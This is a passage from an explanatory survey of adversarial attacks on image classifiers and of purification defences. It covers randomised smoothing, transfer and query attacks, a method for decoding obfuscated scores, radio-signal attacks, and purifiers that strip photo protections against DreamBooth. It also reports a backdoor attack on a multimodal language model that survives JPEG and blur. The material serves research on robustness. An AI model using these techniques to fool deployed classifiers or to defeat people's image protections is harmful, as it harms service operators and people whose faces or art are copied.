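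At 8/255, attacking the realistic version of CRDR with gradients from a lower realism setting left 21.2% accuracy, compared with 23.9% when the attack used its own gradients. At 16/255, attacks using the imitation network left 8.0%, compared with 13.9% for the exact gradient. Räber and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that standard PGD does not fully overcome the masking in CRDR. The 19.2% may therefore still be too high.

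They did not test diffusion-based compression systems, which produce the most realistic images but would have taken too much computation. They also did not repeat the experiments with different random seeds. The most practical limit is that CRDR helped only ordinary classifiers. When they put it in front of 11 leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, accuracy fell for every network at every budget. Under their PGD attack, the accuracy of the strongest network at 4/255 fell from 70.7% to 66.8%.

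### A guarantee from many noisy copies

One-step denoising can also provide a certificate, like the defences against patches but for small changes to the whole image. The method is randomised smoothing. It adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Suppose the classifier gives that class with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

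R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to probability p.

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. The proof relies on the fact that a perturbation only shifts the centre of the noise. A shift of length 0.5 is two standard deviations, so in the worst case it reduces Φ⁻¹(p) from 2.33 to 0.33. The probability of the class then falls from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any attacker, including one who knows everything about the defence.

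Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes p small. Because the theorem holds for any classifier, it also covers a denoiser followed by a classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) used this combination in *Denoised Smoothing*, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) improved on it in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Carlini's team chose a so that the noise level set for the diffusion model matched the noise that smoothing adds, then denoised each copy in one step. Without further training, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points higher than any earlier method.

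One diffusion step worked better than many here. With many steps, the model produced sharper images but also invented details that sometimes changed the class. Smoothing depends on the classifier giving the same answer across noisy copies of an image, so a blurry image that keeps the right content is more useful than a realistic one that doesn't. Räber and colleagues found that realism helped in a different setting, where each image passes once through a deterministic system.

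The guarantee covers only very small changes. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows perturbations of length up to 6.1, so the 71% is not comparable with the ℓ∞ results for adversarially trained models.

The main drawback is the number of copies needed. The defender cannot observe p and has to estimate a lower bound from the votes. If all n copies agree and the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of error, the bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 100 copies this is 0.933, which gives a radius of only 0.375 at σ = 0.25. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes 301 copies if they all agree, and more if some do not. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.80. Purifying 10,000 copies one after another would take about 17 minutes at OSCP's speed of 0.1 seconds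 per copy, and more than 30 hours at DiffPure's 11 seconds.

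## Attackers without gradients, and purifiers that act last

The guarantee of randomised smoothing holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but many attackers know less. Someone who wants to fool an online image-recognition service usually cannot inspect its network, and has to develop the attack using a similar network or the service's answers. A purifier that fails against a fully informed attacker could still be useful if it makes the search for an adversarial example longer or less reliable.

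### Perturbations made on another network

An attacker without access to the target can build a perturbation on a substitute network and rely on it transferring to the target. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried this against the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues, and a purification network called NRP. At each step, their attack averages the gradients for the original image and six blurred, shrunken copies. A perturbation that raises the loss at several sizes depends less on the details of one network. They also combined this with block shuffling, which cuts the image into four pieces and rearranges and rotates them before the attack computes the gradient.

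The table gives the attacks' success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. DIM is an older method that randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the gradient. The last column is for an adversarially trained network without a purifier.

| Attack | Substitutes | Denoiser | Random resizing | NRP | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 1 | 6.9% | 8.0% | 16.1% | 9.4% |
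| Several sizes | 1 | 28.8% | 25.3% | 31.9% | 27.2% |
| Several sizes and block shuffling | 1 | 77.0% | 68.7% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Several sizes and block shuffling | 2 | 90.8% | 84.9% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

An evaluator who tested only DIM would have concluded that all three purifiers stop most transferred attacks. The strongest attack succeeded on most images without using the purifiers. The columns for random resizing and adversarial training are almost the same. Xie and colleagues had combined random resizing with an adversarially trained network for the 2017 competition, so if Guo and colleagues tested that version, the resizing blocked hardly any transferred attacks. The perturbation budget is four times the 4/255 common for ImageNet, and smaller perturbations would probably transfer less well.

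An attacker who knows which transformation the target applies can prepare for it offline. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the effect on a language model that also accepts images. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, and set the perturbation budget at 32/255.

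| Transformation | Attacker unaware | Attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian blur, width 0.5 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Gaussian blur, width 1.0 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Gaussian blur, width 1.5 | 0% | 97.0% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0% | 99.0% |

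Six of the nine settings seemed to stop the attack completely, but none did once the attacker allowed for the transformation. With 4-bit rounding, neighbouring levels are 17 steps apart on the 0–255 scale, so a budget of 32 is enough to move any pixel to the next level up or down. The transformations also slightly worsened the model's captions of clean images, lowering a quality score from 0.185 to between 0.170 and 0.182. An attacker had tampered with one component of this model beforehand, which made it an easier target than an ordinary model. The high success rates therefore don't carry over to other models, but the contrast between the two columns matches the results for image classifiers.

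### Searching with scores

Some services return a score for each class as well as the chosen class. The attacker can then measure the correct class's lead, its score minus the highest other score, and try to push it below zero. One way is to estimate the gradient from small random steps. For a random direction u and a small step μ, the attacker computes

[lead(x + μu) − lead(x)]/μ · u

and averages the results over many directions. Another way is random search. Square Attack changes the colours in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the lead falls.

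Attacking without gradients takes few queries. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). The attack succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet images, after 134 queries on average.

Adding a little random noise to each input can disrupt the search, because the attacker can no longer tell whether a small change in the lead came from their own step or from the noise. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested this on images that the undefended network had classified correctly. With a noise level of 0.01 on pixels between 0 and 1, accuracy after 2,500 Square Attack queries rose from 1.6% to 46.4%, and clean accuracy was 97.4%.

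An attacker can average out the noise, as with EOT, but each draw now uses a query. With 16 draws per measurement, 2,500 queries allow only 156 measurements. Random noise is therefore a bigger obstacle to this attacker than to one who computes gradients on their own machine. The size of that obstacle is uncertain, because Javeri and colleagues report that Square Attack succeeded on 83.5% of images against the same noise level with only 1,000 queries. They used a different network, and they may also have counted an image as broken if a single noisy answer was wrong.

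### Scores that mislead the attacker

A defender can also leave the input alone and change the scores after classification. This is not purification, but it has become a common defence against query attacks because it never changes the chosen class. AAA, one such defence, divides the top class's possible leads over the runner-up into intervals and reverses the order within each one. If the true lead falls from 8 to 7, the reported lead rises from 10 to 11, and the attacker rejects a useful step. An attacker who notices this can search in the opposite direction.

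The Dashed Line Defense of Fu and colleagues tries to mislead searches in both directions. Let b be the bottom of the interval that contains the true lead, and let v be the distance from b to the true lead. With their settings, the intervals are 6 units long and the system reports one of two values:

upper value = b + 1.8 + 0.7v,
lower value = b + 1.8 − 0.3v.

Which of the two values it reports depends on v and switches many times within an interval. At a true lead of 8, the two values are 9.2 and 7.2. At 7, they are 8.5 and 7.5. An attacker who has received 7.2 for the first input will reject the second, which is better for the attack, because both of its possible values are higher than 7.2.

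Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack. The table gives accuracy on WideResNet-50, with noise at level 0.02 for comparison.

| Search method | No defence | Noise | AAA (linear) | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only a lower lead | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept a worse step | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
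| Accept worse steps less and less often | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

AAA collapses when the attacker reverses direction, while the new defence's accuracy never falls below 60.9%. But that figure comes from a search method that leaves even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. Such a weak attack gives little information about how well the defence would withstand a strong one.

The formulas suggest a much stronger attack. Within each interval, the upper values all lie above b + 1.8 and the lower values all lie below it, so an attacker who knows the formulas can tell which kind was reported and calculate the true lead. For example, a reported lead of 7.2 has b = 6 and an excess of 1.2. Because the excess is less than 1.8, this is a lower value, so v = (1.8 − 1.2)/0.3 = 2 and the true lead is 6 + 2 = 8. (If the service returns probabilities, the reported lead is the logarithm of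 the ratio between the two highest.) Ordinary Square Attack on the recovered leads should then do as well as on the undefended network, which it reduced to 1.6%. None of the four tests includes this calculation. Keeping the interval length and slopes secret may not help for long, since an attacker can estimate them by collecting many scores.

Javeri and colleagues instead compute new probabilities for each query, so that an attacker who follows them moves in a direction poorly aligned with the true gradient. This reduced Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7%. The calculation adds about 15% to the running time and distorts the probabilities considerably. On ImageNet, the absolute changes add up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 0.29 of the total probability between classes.

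They also ran two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer. Averaging ten answers per input succeeded on 24.0% of images, and switching direction when progress stopped succeeded on 30.1%. Against AAA, the better of the two succeeded on 40.5%. Averaging cannot help because the defence is not random, so the attacker gets the same answer ten times and reaches the 1,000-query limit sooner. Ordinary Square Attack under the ℓ∞ budget had already succeeded on 33.8% of images. If the adaptive tests used the same budget, which the paper does not state, both were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve on.

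### Searching with labels alone

An attacker can get around manipulated scores by using only the chosen class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which works this way. It starts from a large perturbation that already changes the class, then gradually shrinks the perturbation while keeping the class wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on such attacks. The defence by Javeri and colleagues also preserves the chosen class, so it should have no effect on them either.

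Gradient masking does not stop a label-only attack either. In the earlier rounding example, the classifier labelled a grey value of 0.55 "dark", and the true gradient was zero. An attacker with labels alone can start from white, at 1, and keep halving the distance:

| Query | Value | Rounded | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.75 | light |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.75 | light |
| 3 | 0.606 | 0.50 | dark |
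| 4 | 0.634 | 0.75 | light |

After four queries, the attacker has an adversarial example 0.084 from the original, within the budget of 0.1. With many pixels, the attacker also has to find a good direction, which takes far more queries.

### Inferring an unknown resize or crop

A transformation in front of the classifier can make that search much less efficient. In *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) studied label-only attacks on complete systems, which commonly resize, crop or compress an image before classifying it. Just one of these steps made the best existing attacks up to seven times less effective than they were against the classifier alone.

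The attacks lose efficiency because they explore changes that never reach the classifier. Cropping a 256 × 256 image to 224 × 224 discards 23% of the pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 image to 224 × 224 by picking the nearest pixels uses fewer than 5% of them. An attacker who doesn't know which pixels are used spreads the perturbation over the whole image. In the shrinking example, only about 22% of the perturbation's ℓ2 length then falls on the pixels that are used, so changing only those pixels could have the same effect with a perturbation between four and five times smaller.

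Sitawarin and colleagues found that an attacker can identify the transformation with a few hundred queries. The attacker starts with two almost identical images that the system puts in different classes, so a slight disturbance would probably change the class of at least one. The attacker then alters both images in ways that a suspected transformation would erase, such as repainting a border that a crop would remove. If both classes stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

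The attacker can then search among the small images the classifier receives and convert the result back to full size. With this knowledge, the attacks became as effective as they had been against the classifier alone. An unknown resize or crop therefore adds only a few hundred queries to an attack, which is a small increase when a label-only attack may need thousands. A service could make this harder by limiting queries or by picking a random transformation for each query, although the attacker could still try to learn the range of transformations.

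### What an attacker can change in a radio signal

An attacker targeting a radio sensor may be unable to submit arbitrary inputs. In *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of attacking Wi-Fi sensing, which uses changes in the radio channel to recognise people or their movements. An attacker who has compromised the receiver's software or firmware can edit the channel measurements directly. Otherwise, the attacker has to change the signal before it arrives, for example by altering the transmission or adding well-timed interference.

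The second attacker has much less control. A Wi-Fi receiver estimates the channel at each frequency from a known symbol s. If h is the true channel and n is noise, it receives hs + n and divides by s. Suppose an attacker transmits a signal a at the same time, and g is the channel between the attacker and the receiver. The estimate becomes

h + ga/s + n/s.

The attacker chooses a, but g depends on distances, walls and moving people. To produce a planned change, the attacker has to know g and transmit at exactly the right moment. If there are several antennas, each receives the attacker's signal through a different channel, so the attacker cannot choose the change at each antenna independently.

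Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, estimated how much such limits matter. They attacked five types of network on data from a laboratory and from homes and offices. In half the tests, the attacker could change every measurement separately. In the other half, the perturbation had to vary smoothly over time and across neighbouring frequencies, and be correlated between antennas as real signals are. Each cell gives the attack's success rate without these limits, then with them.

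| Task and data | Full knowledge | Transferred | One perturbation for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, laboratory | 53.5% / 27.1% | 8.8% / 3.5% | 59.1% / 30.3% |
| Activity, homes and offices | 75.4% / 19.3% | 14.4% / 5.0% | 72.3% / 20.5% |
| Identity, laboratory | 8.2% / 7.0% | 0.8% / 0.8% | 0.6% / 0.1% |
| Identity, homes and offices | 2.2% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 10.9% / 0.1% |

The figures for the first two attacks are averages over four budgets, from 1% to 56% of the signal's ℓ2 length. The third attack used only one budget, 32%, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. This attack may be the most realistic of the three, because an attacker transmitting over the air would struggle to measure a signal and tailor a perturbation to it before it has passed.

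The limits greatly reduced the success of all three attacks on activity recognition. On identification, they clearly weakened only the attack that uses a single perturbation for all inputs, whose success rate fell from 10.9% to 0.1% in homes and offices. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is inherently more robust. However, the attacks on identification had to produce a particular wrong identity, while those on activity recognition could aim for any wrong answer, which may explain part of the difference. The rise from 2.2% to 5.4% under the limits also suggests a weak attack, because every perturbation that meets the limits was also available without them. The unrestricted search must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

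These limits only approximate a real channel, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes transmitted nothing over the air. Their results are still relevant to the car-key experiment, where FGSM chose the direction of change separately for each of 6,144 values. A thief with one transmitter could hardly reproduce such a pattern, because a single waveform would reach all six sensors through different channels. But the thief doesn't have to stay within a small ε, and a powerful transmitter could change the signal far more than the digital attack did.

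Digital tests that ignore physical limits could also make a purifier look better than it would be in practice. A smoothing filter removes rapid, independent changes to the measurements, which a real transmitter would struggle to produce. The slower changes that a transmitter can produce would mostly pass through the filter. A useful test would therefore both apply the physical limits and include the purifier in the attack.

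### Purifying protected photographs

Sometimes the person who adds the perturbation is the one who needs protection. DreamBooth, a method for customising image generators, can teach a generator to reproduce someone's face from a few photographs. To prevent this, people can add small perturbations to their photographs before posting them, so that a generator trained on the photographs fails to learn the face. Artists can protect their work from imitation in the same way. However, anyone who wants to copy the face or style can purify the images before training a generator on them.

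*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four such protections for photographs against simple filters and diffusion purifiers. The filtering method repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging only nearby pixels of similar colour. A guided filter then restores structure, using the input photograph as a reference. The method needs no training and no knowledge of machine learning.

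The diffusion purifiers were DiffPure and GrIDPure. DiffPure can distort a face when it adds a lot of noise. To avoid this, GrIDPure divides a large photograph into overlapping squares, adds and removes a little noise several times, and blends each result with the previous version.

None of the four protections remained effective after purification, and the simple filters were enough to let DreamBooth learn the face again. The protectors in Chen and colleagues' tests had the advantage of knowing which generator and training prompt the copier would use, but they had not designed their perturbations to survive these purifiers. The result is therefore comparable to tests of classifiers in which the attacker does not know about the purifier, where filters also often do well.

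One of the protections, HF-ADB, puts stronger changes into the fine detail of the photograph, on the theory that these are harder to filter out. Chen and colleagues found that its perturbations resisted purification better than those of the other protections, but failed to protect the face even before purification. Many protections also left visible stripes, which could alert a copier that the photograph needs purifying.

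### The advantage of moving last

When a purifier defends a classifier, the defender chooses the purifier first and an informed attacker then designs a perturbation to get through it. With a protected photograph, the copier chooses the purifier after the perturbation is already in place. The table shows how well the generator learns the face, on a scale from 0 to 100, in a hypothetical case with two possible perturbations and two purifiers.

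| | Blur | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Fine pattern | 90 | 20 |
| Broad pattern | 20 | 90 |

The protector has to publish first, so the copier picks the purifier that removes the published pattern and scores 90. If the copier had to commit to one of the same purifiers first, the protector would choose the pattern that survives it, and the copier would score 20.

The general rule is an inequality. Let V(δ, P) be the copier's result with perturbation δ and purifier P. Then

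max over P of [min over δ of V(δ, P)] ≤ min over δ of [max over P of V(δ, P)].

The left side is the copier's result when the copier commits first, and the right side is the copier's result when the protector commits first. Moving last can therefore never hurt the copier. The two sides are equal if one perturbation works against every purifier. A protector could try to build such a perturbation by averaging over many purifiers, as an attacker does with EOT.

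The copier has other advantages over someone defending a classifier. A car has to process each signal immediately, but a copier can spend minutes on a photograph, try several purifiers and keep the best result. The copier needs only a few usable photographs, so the purifier doesn't have to preserve accuracy on a stream of unknown inputs. The protector also has to plan for purifiers that don't exist yet, because a copier can apply next year's purifier to a photograph posted today, and the person in it cannot replace the copies others have already saved.
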